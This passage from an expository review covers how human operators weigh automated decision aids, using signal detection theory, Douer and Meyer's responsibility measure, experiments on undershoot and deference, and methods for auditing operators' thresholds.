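Effective sensitivity measures how well the pair performs, but not how much of the decision depends on the operator. Douer and Meyer developed a measure of this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They define an operator's *responsibility* as the share of uncertainty about the operator's choice that remains once the aid's output is known:

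responsibility = (uncertainty about the choice, given the aid's output) / (uncertainty about the choice)

If an operator declares a signal with probability q, the uncertainty about their choice is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q) bits. This is 1 bit when both choices are equally likely and 0 when the choice is certain.

In the running example, the operator declares a signal in 4.2% of all cases, which gives an uncertainty of 0.253 bits. They declare one after 61% of alerts (0.97 bits) and after 0.7% of silences (0.06 bits). The average of these two uncertainties, weighted by how often alerts and silences occur, is 0.114 bits. The operator's responsibility is therefore 0.114 / 0.253, or 45%.

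For the four pairings in the factory experiment, the predicted values for a student who uses the aid perfectly are:

| | Aid with d′ = 1 | Aid with d′ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Student with d′ = 1 | 69% | 12% |
| Student with d′ = 2.3 | 87% | 47% |

Douer and Meyer prove that the operator's responsibility falls as the aid improves and rises as the operator improves, provided that the aid and the operator use the same values for the outcomes. In their main example, the operator's responsibility drops below 20% once the aid's d′ is more than double the operator's.

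The operator's responsibility can be much higher when the operator and the aid's designer disagree about costs or base rates. With an aid three times as sensitive as the operator, that responsibility is below 10% if their criteria are similar, but 40% to 50% if the criteria differ by more than a factor of ten. The operator then has good reason to overrule a more accurate aid, because its alarm threshold reflects the designer's priorities.

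### What a low value means for a human safeguard

Governments and companies often promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or can veto an automated system's actions. Douer and Meyer apply their measure to weapons that select targets automatically. They cite a US Department of Defense policy that requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon could meet such a requirement even if its operator's responsibility were close to zero.

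Their model gives the same value whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless the operator objects, because in both cases the operator has the final word and the same information. The model doesn't include time, however, and an operator with only seconds to object may in practice have less control than one who must approve before the weapon fires.

With a value of 12%, the operator rarely changes the outcome. A student in that pairing who used the aid perfectly would overrule it on about 1.6% of items and be right about three times in five, which would raise accuracy from 87.5% to 87.8%. An organisation that presents this person as the main protection against the aid's errors promises far more than they can deliver, and may blame them unfairly when something goes wrong. Douer and Meyer borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people who carry the moral and legal responsibility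 for a system's failures.

A high responsibility value does not guarantee safety either, because an operator who ignored the aid and tossed a coin would have a responsibility of 100%. The measure also ignores the stakes, so dismissing a false alert counts the same whether acting on it would have killed someone or had a trivial effect. Anyone assessing a safeguard needs to know the pair's error rates and the harm those errors cause, as well as the operator's responsibility.

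The average also doesn't settle who is to blame for a particular event. Douer and Meyer propose scoring each decision by how reasonable it was, given what the operator knew. The score is 1 for the action with the highest expected value and falls exponentially as the chosen action gets worse. In their example of an operator who rightly overrode an alert, passing the case was worth 16 points more than declaring a signal, so declaring a signal would have scored e⁻¹⁶, or about one in ten million. But the score depends on the unit of value. If each unit were worth ten points, the same action would score 0.2. The score ranks actions sensibly, but an inquiry should be wary of reading much into its exact value.

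One reply is that operators do more than the model includes. The model assumes that the operator's and the aid's abilities stay the same and that the operator knows how accurate the aid is, but designers often keep an operator because conditions change and aids fail in unexpected ways. An operator may also have information the aid lacks. Meyer and Kuchar make a similar point about aids, which can be worth having even if they don't improve detection, for example because they save effort or help the operator keep track of the wider situation. They ask designers to specify and demonstrate such benefits, and it seems fair to ask the same about the benefits of keeping an operator.

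To estimate an operator's value as a backup, suppose that the aid in the running example breaks down and stays silent on every case, and that the operator does not notice. An operator with a d′ of 2 who keeps using the right cutoff for a working aid would still catch 32% of signals, compared with 74% if they knew they were working alone. An operator with a d′ of 1 would catch only 1%. The less skilled operator was right to trust the silence of a working aid, but that trust makes them almost useless as a backup unless they can tell that the aid has failed.

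Douer and Meyer also expect that people who contribute very little may lose motivation, or interfere more than they should in order to feel involved. Either reaction would probably make the pair perform worse than calculated.

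## How far people shift in experiments

In most experiments, people demand less evidence of their own after an alert than after silence, as the contingent criterion rule prescribes, but the difference is too small. Researchers had observed this *undershoot* before they began studying automated aids. Meyer and Kuchar list studies from the 1960s onwards in which people working alone adjusted their criterion too little when the base rate or the payoffs changed. Psychologists call this pattern "sluggish beta", and researchers have also found it in factory inspection, dental X-ray reading and military target detection.

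Early experiments with aids gave the same result. In 1974, J. D. Ingleby had people listen for a sound with the help of a visual cue, and they gave the cue too little weight except when it was highly accurate. Then they seemed to stop listening carefully, although the sound was still the better source of information. In Murrell's 1977 experiment, people searching for a long line segment also responded too little to their cue. Two studies from 2001, one by Masha Maltz and Joachim Meyer and one by Meyer alone, used a simulated production task with a red or green light. People gave more weight to a more accurate light, but still too little. They also kept responding to the light when it was unrelated to the state of the system and they should not have shifted at all.

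In a later study, Assaf Botzer, Meyer and Yisrael Parmet (2013) reduced the contrast of the image to make faulty items harder to see. The extra effort of spotting them did not lead people to rely more on the aid's cues.

### The factory experiment

Douer and Meyer's factory task allows a direct comparison between students' cutoffs and the calculated ones. Each of the 60 students judged 100 items with the weaker aid and 100 with the stronger one. The first 50 items in each set were mainly for learning, and the screen showed after every decision whether it was correct. The averages were:

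| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Right gap between cutoffs | Observed gap | Best effective sensitivity | Observed effective sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Only the more skilled students with the weaker aid had the right gap. Both groups distinguished too little between the two aids. The gap, measured as a shift in ln β, should have been 2.3 larger with the stronger aid in both groups, but it was 0.8 larger for the less skilled students and 0.9 for the more skilled.

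The less skilled students would have done better by copying all of the stronger aid's answers, which would have given them an effective sensitivity of 2.3 instead of 2.0. Douer and Meyer repeated this pairing in a second experiment with 30 new students. The gap between their cutoffs was again 2.0, with averages of −1 after a red light and 1 after a green one. The best cutoffs would have been −1.95 and 1.95.

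A student with those average cutoffs would overrule the aid on about 10 of every 100 items and be right on only about 4 of those 10. A perfect user would overrule it on fewer than 2 of every 100. The student would be right about half the time when overruling a red light. When overruling a green light, the student would be wrong more than twice as often as right, because only 9% of the items with a green light were defective and a moderately tall rectangle is too weak a reason to reject one.

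Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability. The questionnaires only partly support this. On a seven-point scale, students in the second experiment rated the aid's ability to tell good items from bad 5.9 on average, and their own 4.1. They knew that the aid was better, but they may not have realised how much better, or how rarely they should overrule it.

Alternatively, the students may have expected the aid to make the same mistakes they did. The correlation of 0.5 considered earlier would explain the gaps for the two evenly matched pairs. With that correlation, though, the less skilled students should always have agreed with the stronger aid, and the more skilled students should have almost ignored the weaker one, but neither group did.

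Measurement may exaggerate the undershoot. In 50 decisions, a student would see only two or three defects that the stronger aid had missed and about four intact items that it had flagged. With so few cases, the usual correction for rates of 0 and 1 pulls the estimated cutoffs towards zero, so even a less skilled student who used the stronger aid perfectly would appear to have a gap of about 3 instead of 3.9. The observed gap of 2.0 is still well below that.

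### An aid with the wrong alarm threshold

The second experiment also included an aid with the same d′ of 2.3 but an alarm threshold set for someone much more worried about missing defects than the students' payoffs warranted. It caught 99.6% of the defects but also flagged 65% of the intact items. About 80% of its lights were red, and half of those red lights were correct, compared with 99% of the green lights.

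The best cutoffs for a student with a d′ of 1 were −0.4 after a red light and 4.6 after a green one. In practice, this meant treating a red light as a weak hint and passing every item with a green light. The students' cutoffs averaged −0.1 after a red light and 0.6 after a green one.

The observed gap was therefore 0.7 when the right one was 5.0, which looks like the worst result in either experiment. Douer and Meyer point out that this is misleading, because the students were close to the best cutoff after a red light, and most lights were red. The cutoff after a green light is also hard to measure, because only about ten of the 50 scored items had a green light and hardly any of those were defective. Under the usual correction, a student who passed all ten would have an estimated cutoff of about 1, so a test this short could not have revealed a cutoff of 4.6.

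However, the students' effective sensitivity was 1.0, no higher than the rectangles alone allowed, while the best possible value was 1.4. They could have reached 1.3 by passing every item with a green light and judging the others as if they had no aid.

### An aid that was right 93% of the time

The students in the factory task had to learn each aid's accuracy from experience, but in the 2017 study Bartlett and McCarley told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time. The task was to decide whether an image made of orange and blue dots was mostly orange or mostly blue. Each participant made 100 scored decisions alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after each one whether it was correct. The study included three experiments, with 36 to 40 participants in each.

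The aid raised participants' sensitivity (d′) by an average of 0.54, from about 2.2 to about 2.7, which was still below the aid's own d′ of 3. With orange as the signal, the cutoffs Bartlett and McCarley fitted to the combined data were −0.54 when the aid answered "orange" and 0.60 when it answered "blue". The best cutoffs would have been −1.19 and 1.19, so participants made about half of the right shift, much like the less skilled students with the stronger aid in the factory task.

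In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants who used that number perfectly would have raised the pair's sensitivity to about 3.7, but they did no better than those who saw only the aid's answer. Even a simple rule could have helped them somewhat, such as deferring to the aid when the number was high and trusting themselves otherwise. In the third experiment, participants gained or lost 5 points for each decision, which also made no clear difference.

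In her doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) tried other ways of presenting the aid's evidence, including confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions. People still used the aid very inefficiently with every one.

The undershoot in the dot experiments was about as large after one answer as after the other, and the same was true in the factory task when the aid's threshold matched the payoffs. In another experiment for her thesis, Bartlett had people do a simulated baggage-screening task with a 95%-reliable aid. Contrary to some earlier studies, she found no evidence that the aid's false alarms harmed people's performance more than its misses did.

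### Better aids and harder tasks

Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Only the two more reliable aids improved people's performance, but people fell far short of the best performance possible with those aids. They came close to the best performance possible with the 60% aid.

This does not mean that people understood the poor aid better. Ignoring a poor aid costs very little, as a calculation for an operator with a d′ of 2 shows. It assumes that signals and noise are equally common and that both kinds of error are equally bad:

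| Aid's accuracy | Accuracy if the operator ignores the aid | With half the right shift | With the right shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| 85% | 84.1% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| 96% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 96.6% |

An operator who ignores the aid entirely loses only half a percentage point with the 60% aid, but more than 12 points with the 96% aid. With the 96% aid, even an operator who shifts their threshold half as far as they should does worse than the aid alone. An organisation that tests its operators with a mediocre aid could therefore conclude that they use aids well, then gain less than it expected from buying a better one.

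*Leaving money on the table* extended this result to the difficulty of the operator's own task. Its 127 participants worked with and without an aid, and the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between groups. Performance with the aid fell furthest below the best possible level when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The paper's explanation is that people fail to rely more on an aid when it is better or when they need it more.

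Difficulty may matter because a lower d′ calls for a larger move of the cutoff, as calculated earlier. People who move it by a similar distance in easy and hard tasks will therefore undershoot more in the hard ones. In the factory task, the less skilled students moved their cutoffs further than the skilled ones with the stronger aid (2.0 compared with 1.1), but they should have moved them more than twice as far.

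Automation may have little to do with this. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, participants had no aid, and the experimenters varied the base rate and image contrast. Participants' cutoffs were further from optimal when contrast was low. Part of this difference comes from the unit of measurement, since a person who makes the same fraction of the right shift in ln β has a larger cutoff error when d′ is low.

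### Confidence and trust

If overconfidence caused undershoot, the most confident people would use an aid least. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested this in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, with 80 students doing a quality-control task. The students' own d′ averaged 1.8. Half had an aid with a d′ of 2.6, and half had one with a d′ of 1.05. All the students learned during training whether each decision was right, and half kept getting this feedback during the test.

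Without feedback during the test, students with the better aid had a gap of 1.4 between their cutoffs, when the ideal gap was about 2.5. Their sensitivity was 2.0, not significantly better than when they worked alone. With feedback, the gap rose to 2.3 and their sensitivity to 2.5, which was still slightly below the aid's.

The students' confidence in their unaided decisions (3.5 on a five-point scale) was about the same as their trust in the better aid (3.4), although the aid was much more accurate. This looks like overconfidence or too little trust, but students who were more confident after working alone did not use the aid any less. Trust measured after training correlated modestly with reliance (0.31) and did not correlate with compliance.

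Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people see the aid as a teammate, and so feel they should contribute something even when the aid is better than they are, and accept some of its advice even when it is worse. This could explain why people underuse good aids and respond to useless ones, but the experiment did not test it.

The results for the students with the worse aid are harder to explain. The contingent criterion rule implies that these students should have used the aid, since a gap of about 0.9 would have raised their sensitivity from 1.8 to about 2.0. Wiczorek and Meyer, however, write that they should have ignored it because it was less sensitive than they were. The students' actual gaps were close to 0.9, at 0.7 without feedback and 1.1 with it, but their sensitivity fell to 1.6, so something other than the size of the gaps must have caused the fall.

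### Did people shift their cutoffs at all?

One candidate is deference. Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 paper describes several strategies for settling a disagreement with the aid:

| Strategy | What the operator does when the aid disagrees |
|---|---|
| Contingent criterion | Overrules the aid if their own evidence is strong enough |
| Deference | Adopts the aid's answer on a fixed share of cases, however strong their own evidence is |
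| Coin flip | Defers half the time |
| Probability matching | Defers at a rate equal to the aid's accuracy, such as 93% of the time for a 93%-reliable aid |

Coin flip and probability matching are special cases of deference. People often match probabilities in games of chance. If a red card comes up 70% of the time, many people guess "red" on about 70% of turns, although they would win more often by guessing it every time.

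As noted earlier, any of these strategies can look like a shifted criterion. Suppose an operator with a d′ of 2 keeps the cutoff at 0 and tosses a coin whenever the aid disagrees. Working alone, this operator would declare a signal in 84% of signal cases and 16% of noise cases. After an alert, the operator declares a signal in all of those cases plus half of the rest. After silence, the operator declares one in only half of those cases:

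| | Signal cases declared | Noise cases declared | Apparent cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an alert | 92% | 58% | −0.8 |
| After silence | 42% | 8% | 0.8 |

The coin-flipper's cutoff never moved, but the standard formula gives two different cutoffs. If the aid were right 93% of the time, the best cutoffs would be about −1.3 and 1.3, so a researcher would see typical undershoot. The apparent cutoffs are calculated without using the aid's accuracy, so the coin-flipper would show the same apparent shift with a useless aid. Deference could therefore explain why Meyer's participants kept responding to an uninformative light.

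The difference matters most when the operator's own evidence is very strong. An operator with a cutoff of 0.8 after silence will catch almost every obvious signal that the aid misses, while the coin-flipper will let half of them through. An organisation that keeps an operator to catch the aid's obvious mistakes needs to know which kind of operator it has.

### Testing the rival explanations

A strategy can predict how well people perform without describing how they decide. Of the strategies Bartlett and McCarley compared with the results of their dot experiments, probability matching came closest to participants' overall sensitivity, overestimating it by only 0.11. But someone who matched probabilities by deferring to the aid 93% of the time would have apparent cutoffs of about −2 and 2, roughly three times as extreme as those in the experiments.

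They then fitted more flexible models to sensitivity and cutoffs together. The contingent criterion model, with both cutoffs free to vary, scored 2375 on a measure of fit that penalises complexity, where lower is better. A deference model in which each person had their own rate scored 2374. The usual minimum difference for favouring one model is 3, so the scores favoured neither.

Bartlett and McCarley lean towards the contingent criterion model because the deference model fitted best when people's rates of deferring to the aid were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it seems unlikely that people have no common tendency. Their argument is reasonable but weak, because the participants received no instructions about how often to follow the aid.

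The published averages allow a rougher test. A given gap between apparent cutoffs implies a higher effective sensitivity if the operator shifts the cutoff than if they keep it fixed and sometimes defer. The next table takes the observed gap in each experiment and calculates the sensitivity that each strategy would produce:

| Experiment | Operator's d′ | Aid's d′ | Observed gap | Sensitivity if operators deferred | Observed sensitivity | Sensitivity if operators shifted |
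|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory task | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Factory task | 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Factory task | 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Factory task | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Dot images | 2.2 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Quality control, no feedback | 1.8 | 1.05 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Quality control, feedback | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
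| Quality control, no feedback | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Quality control, feedback | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

In every row, the observed sensitivity is lower than shifting alone would produce, and in seven of the nine it lies between the two predictions. Deference also explains the puzzling result with the worse aid in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment. Students who adopted that aid's answer on about a fifth of items would have a gap of about 0.7 and a sensitivity of 1.6, as the group without feedback did.

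This calculation treats each group as one average person. Other weaknesses, such as fatigue or a cutoff that varies from one decision to the next, also lower sensitivity and could produce a similar pattern. In the factory task, the operator's d′ is the value built into the rectangles, and the students may have judged height less precisely than that value implies. They always worked with an aid, so their own sensitivity was never measured directly.

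Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) made a more careful comparison in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*. In two experiments, participants judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present, and different groups did an easier or a harder version of the task. A model in which people choose at random on each trial between a contingent criterion and deference fitted the results better than a model of either strategy alone.

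If the mixture model is right, the same person is too sceptical of the aid on some trials, giving its answer too little weight against their own evidence, and too trusting on others, adopting its answer outright. An average measure of trust would hide both faults. The mixture model also includes the other two models as extreme cases, so it can always fit the data at least as well as either. A better fit is therefore weaker evidence for it than it would be for a less flexible model.

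### Searching for a knife

These experiments used rectangles, dots or numbers, which people can take in at a glance. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) had participants decide whether X-ray images of luggage contained a knife. The aid was right 93% of the time and gave its answer in words. Three experiments varied whether the aid's answer came before or after the image, how certain participants could be about what the knife looked like, and how common knives were.

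Performance was similar in all three and closest to the coin-flip strategy, the least efficient one the researchers considered. It was also much further below the best possible level than in the earlier dot experiments.

When two detectors settle every disagreement by tossing a coin, their joint hit and false-alarm rates are the averages of their separate rates. If a screener were right 75% of the time and the aid 93%, together they would be right 84% of the time, which is 9 points better than the screener alone and 9 points worse than the aid alone.

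The dot experiments had already shown that a strategy can match people's sensitivity without matching their cutoffs, so this result does not prove that the participants used a coin-toss strategy. Searching a cluttered image also gives people more ways to lose information, such as ending the search early when the aid reports no knife.

### How an aid's answer changes people's beliefs

Yes-or-no decisions show only which side of a cutoff a person's evidence fell on. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked for probabilities instead. In each of 160 rounds, participants saw a photo of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from 377 people.

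In almost every case, people either kept their first estimate or moved it toward the AI's answer. The average change was 7 percentage points. The largest changes came when the AI contradicted someone who had been nearly certain, and people whose first estimate was nearer 50% moved less.

Bayes' rule predicts the opposite pattern. Suppose that "Over 21" is five times as likely to appear for someone over 21 as for someone younger. It should then raise an estimate from 50% to 83%, but from 2% to only 9%. A person who is nearly certain has strong evidence, which a moderately reliable AI should not easily overturn. Kovach and colleagues found that a version of Bayes' rule that allows people to give the AI too much or too little weight fitted the data worse than two alternatives.

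In one of those alternatives, people move a fixed share of the way from their own estimate towards a typical belief that agrees with the AI. Averaged over many trials, this looks much like deference, because someone who adopted the AI's view on a fifth of trials and ignored it on the rest would also change their estimate most, on average, when it was furthest from the AI's. The two explanations imply different behaviour on individual trials, but both conflict with the idea that people simply add the AI's evidence to their own and give it too little weight.

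An alternative explanation is that people who enter 0% or 100% are less certain than their estimate implies, and so can shift further. Kovach and colleagues allowed for this in the Bayesian model, but the model still fitted less well than the alternatives.

People also changed their estimates little when the AI agreed with them. Once someone put the probability that the person was over 21 above about 62%, the answer "Over 21" had no detectable average effect on their estimate. The same was true of "Under 21" once their estimate was below 31%. This is harmless if people only have to say which answer is more likely, but it matters when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose an operator in the running example has inspected a case and thinks there is a 10% chance of a signal. Silence from the aid should reduce this to 1.2%, below the 2% at which declaring a signal is worthwhile. An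 operator who took the silence only as confirmation would stay at 10% and declare a signal, which would probably be a false alarm.

About half of the participants received details of how the AI was trained and how accurate it was, and the others received none. Both groups showed the same patterns, so not knowing the AI's accuracy cannot be the whole explanation.

### What these experiments leave open

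Signals were common in most of these tasks. They made up 40% of items in Douer and Meyer's experiments and half in Wiczorek and Meyer's. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, half of the images contained a gun or a knife. The paper justifies this proportion on the grounds that changing it affects people's response bias but not how well they detect targets. That may be good enough for a study of detection, but response bias is another name for the cutoff, so a study of cutoffs needs realistic base rates.

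Rare signals could change the results in either direction. In the running example, the aid misses one signal in every 1,000 cases, so a participant who judged 200 cases would probably never see it miss one. After a long run of correct silences, operators might treat silence as proof that nothing is wrong, and the undershoot after silence could disappear or turn into an overshoot. They might also search less carefully, as people do when targets are rare. Most alerts would be false, which could make operators dismiss them too readily.

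People still respond to an aid in experiments with less common signals. In Kunar's mammogram study, 10% of the images contained a cancer, and students raised more false alarms on healthy images that the aid had marked than on healthy images it had not. But cancers in screening and attacks on a computer network are far rarer than that.

Nearly all participants were students or other volunteers who spent about an hour on an unfamiliar task for small rewards. In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, 48 of the 60 were from the engineering faculty, so they may have been more comfortable with probabilities than most people. Wiczorek and Meyer acknowledge that real operators have far more training and experience with their aids, but expect the basic tendencies to be similar. The title of a 2024 conference paper by Bartlett and McCarley, *Experts and Non-Experts Use Diagnostic Aids Inefficiently* (listed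 on the University of Adelaide's *Dr Megan Bartlett* page), suggests that expertise does not eliminate the inefficiency.

Participants in the factory and dot experiments also learned immediately whether each decision was right, including when they passed an item after a green light or rejected the aid's answer. They shifted their thresholds too little even with better feedback than most operators get.

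The aids' errors in these two tasks were unrelated to how difficult an item looked, so the results cannot show whether people notice shared errors and adjust for them.

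## Checking operators' thresholds and correcting them

Undershoot is common enough in experiments that an organisation should test its own operators for it. To do so, it needs cases whose true status it already knows, including some where the aid stayed silent.

### An audit with known cases

The audit uses four groups of cases: signals with an alert, noise with an alert, signals without an alert, and noise without an alert. The missed signals come from the thorough checks of silent cases described earlier. Operators judge all the cases with the aid's output in view, as they would at work. The organisation then calculates d′ and c separately for alerts and for silences, multiplies each pair to get ln β, and compares the difference between the two ln β values with the shift that the aid's accuracy warrants.

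Suppose that each group has 200 cases and the aid is the one in the running example:

| Aid's output | Signals declared | Noise cases declared | d′ | c | ln β | β | Right β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | −0.68 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Silence | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 18.8 |

The operator's threshold shifts by 0.79 + 0.68, or about 1.5, which is 29% of the 5.1 the aid warrants. As the last two columns show, the operator demands about 4.6 times as much evidence as they should after an alert, and only about an eighth as much as they should after silence.

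In 10,000 ordinary cases, this operator would miss 13 signals and raise 1,089 false alarms, 940 of them after silence. The total cost would be 1,739 units, compared with 995 for the aid alone. With the right criteria and the same skill, the cost would be about 860.

The operator's accuracy would not reveal the problem. They were right in 77.5% of the test cases, but with the correct criteria they would have been right in only 62%, because half of the silent cases in the test were signals. Similarly, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that participants were about equally accurate with two styles of AI support, but that the style built around recommendations led them to accept weaker evidence.

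Because this test uses equal groups, an alert is as common for noise as for signals, so operators who noticed would be right to stop shifting. Mixing the known cases into ordinary work and giving no feedback on them is safer. In the running example, the aid misses 10 signals in 10,000 cases. Adding 200 archived misses to 200,000 ordinary cases would double that rate and lower the correct ln β after silence by 0.7, which is small compared with a warranted shift of 5.1.

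The audit also needs plenty of noise cases, because an operator who declared a signal in every case would catch every real one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* applies the same principle to people who check AI-assisted work. It scores catching errors and leaving correct content alone separately, and a candidate must do both well to be rated as skilled.

### Small samples and empty cells

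With 200 cases in each group, the 95% range for the operator's shift is about 1.0 to 1.9, or 20% to 37% of the right amount, which is precise enough to establish a large undershoot. An organisation can calculate such a range by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the cases at random many times and repeating the calculation. Cases from the same patient or machine are not independent, so it should redraw them as a group. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this method in a similar audit of language models that judge whether a text is AI-written. Telling a model that 80% of the texts are AI-written, instead of 20%, should move its log-odds by 2.77 on every text, and the study compares the actual movement with that figure.

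Most organisations will have far fewer than 200 missed signals. If the audit had only 10 and the operator declared 6 of them, the true hit rate after silence could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which would put d′ between 0.6 and 2.5 and the cutoff between 0.05 and 0.96.

Even so, the organisation can put an upper limit on the shift without any missed signals at all. If the operator's evidence follows bell curves of equal width, then

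largest possible shift in ln β = ½ × [z(hit rate after an alert)² + z(false-alarm rate after silence)²]

Both rates come from the groups that are easier to fill. For the audited operator, they are 90% and 10%, so the upper limit on their shift is 1.64, or 32% of the warranted shift. The operator is therefore shifting far too little, however they respond to the signals the aid misses. The limit can only reveal undershoot, and an operator may still be undershooting when it is higher than the warranted shift.

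Rates of 0% and 100% need the correction described earlier, which adds one half to each count. The organisation should apply it to every group, including those without an empty cell, so that operators remain comparable. But the corrected β depends heavily on the number of cases in the test. Suppose an operator declares 60% of the signals after silence and raises no false alarms. With 20 cases in each group, the corrected β is about 7, and with 200 it is about 50. The first value suggests a criterion well below 18.8 and the second suggests one well above it, although the operator's observed rates are the same in both tests.

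A good operator will often produce an empty cell. With a d′ of 2 and the right criterion, an operator would raise false alarms in 0.68% of noise cases where the AI is silent, so a set of 200 such cases would produce no false alarms about a quarter of the time. These cases are plentiful, so the organisation can include 2,000 of them and expect about 14 false alarms.

An audit of thresholds should also require operators to choose an answer. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, but it allowed "Not sure" and left those answers out of the calculation of d′. Doing the same in an audit would inflate d′ for an operator who avoided the hard cases.

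### Telling a moved cutoff from deference

As the coin-toss example showed, deference can look like a moved cutoff. Suppose a second operator never moves their cutoff and, on their own, would declare a signal in 88% of signal cases and 15% of noise cases. When the aid disagrees with them, they adopt its answer 18% of the time after an alert and 32% of the time after silence. This operator would produce the same table as the first.

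The two differ on obvious cases. To identify these, the organisation can have other operators judge the cases without the aid, then group the missed signals by how many of these operators catch them. The next table gives the expected share of signals declared after silence. The figures for the operator who shifts are based on an assumed unaided cutoff halfway between the two measured cutoffs.

| Share of unaided operators who catch the signal | Declared by an operator who shifts | Declared by an operator who defers |
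|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 34% |
| 90% | 80% | 62% |
| 99% | 97% | 68% |

Alerts on plainly harmless cases provide a similar test. If unaided operators would declare only 1% of these cases, an operator who shifts their threshold would accept about 3% of the alerts, and one who defers to the AI would accept about 19%.

An organisation can tell these two operators apart by testing each on twenty obvious signals that the aid missed. If it classes anyone who catches at least 18 as shifting, it will misclassify each type about 2% of the time. Tikhomirov and colleagues found a mixture, which suggests that real operators may do some of both. Such operators would score somewhere in between.

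An operator who sometimes skips the inspection when the AI is silent will miss even obvious signals. A log of which cases the operator opened, and for how long, can help distinguish skipping from deference, where the operator looks but then accepts the AI's judgment. An operator who skips inspections needs more time or a reason to look, while one who defers needs a better rule for handling disagreements with the AI.

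### Telling operators how the aid errs

The simplest remedy is to tell operators what kind of mistakes the aid makes. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tried this with 70 adults who searched sonar images, half of which contained a naval mine. An automated target recognition system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. Its d′ was 2 throughout, but its threshold changed between blocks. At one setting it gave false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines. At the other it gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. The researchers told only one of the two groups of participants the false-alarm rate before each block.

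When the system raised more false alarms, the uninformed group became more willing to report a mine, and their average cutoff fell from 1.12 to 1.01. The informed group's fell only from 1.12 to 1.09. (The paper calls this measure β but gives the formula for c.) For a person with a d′ of 2 who minded misses and false alarms equally, perfect use of the aid would have lowered the overall cutoff by about 0.05, so the informed group's change was slightly closer to the ideal. The informed group also trusted the system more.

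But the information did not significantly improve their ability to detect mines. Across both groups, participants were right 81% of the time with the first setting and 82% with the second, compared with 84% in their second block without the aid. Perfect use would have produced about 90%. The paper reports a single cutoff for each block, covering images with and without a box, so it doesn't show whether the information changed the gap between the cutoffs for the two kinds of image.

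The instructions may have limited the benefit. They gave the false-alarm rates as 24% or 12% of "the trials", but these were percentages of the mine-free images only. They also gave no miss rate, so participants could not work out how strongly the absence of a box indicated that there was no mine.

### Choosing which probability to state

An operator who knows the aid's hit and false-alarm rates still has to combine them with the base rate, which most people find hard. The organisation can do the calculation for them and state the probability of a signal after an alert and after silence. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared giving operators these probabilities with two alternatives. Sixty participants steered a simulated swarm of drones while watching for people in its photographs, with help from a threat detector. The steering task and the photographs were on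 separate displays, and participants could see only one at a time, so checking the photographs interrupted the steering.

Each group received one type of information about the detector. The table shows what they learned about the less accurate of two versions, and how often they left the photographs unchecked and reported nothing when it was silent:

| Information given | Figures for the less accurate detector | Silences accepted without checking |
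|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% |
| Hit rate and correct rejection rate | 87% and 69% | 38% |
| Share of alerts and of silences that are correct | 54% and 92% | 84% |

With the more accurate detector, the figures in the last column were 80%, 60% and 91%. The information did not significantly affect how often participants accepted an alert without checking or how accurately they detected threats. Participants who received the hit and correct rejection rates steered worst and had the lowest total scores, while the other two groups had similar totals.

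The separate probabilities changed where people looked more than how well they judged what they saw. This helps when attention is scarce, but it does not correct a cutoff. The comparison also put the hit and correct rejection rates at a disadvantage, because nobody told the participants that 30% of the trials contained a threat. Participants did learn after every trial whether they had been right, which few operators do at work.

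Du and colleagues assume that the ideal share of silences to accept unchecked equals the share that are correct, so a participant should check 3% of silences when 97% are correct. This would make sense only if participants knew which 3% to check. If all silences look alike from the steering display, the same choice is best for every silence. Participants should therefore check every silence if the interruption loses fewer points than checking is expected to gain, and otherwise check none. With the better detector, checking a silence could gain at most 0.16 points on average.

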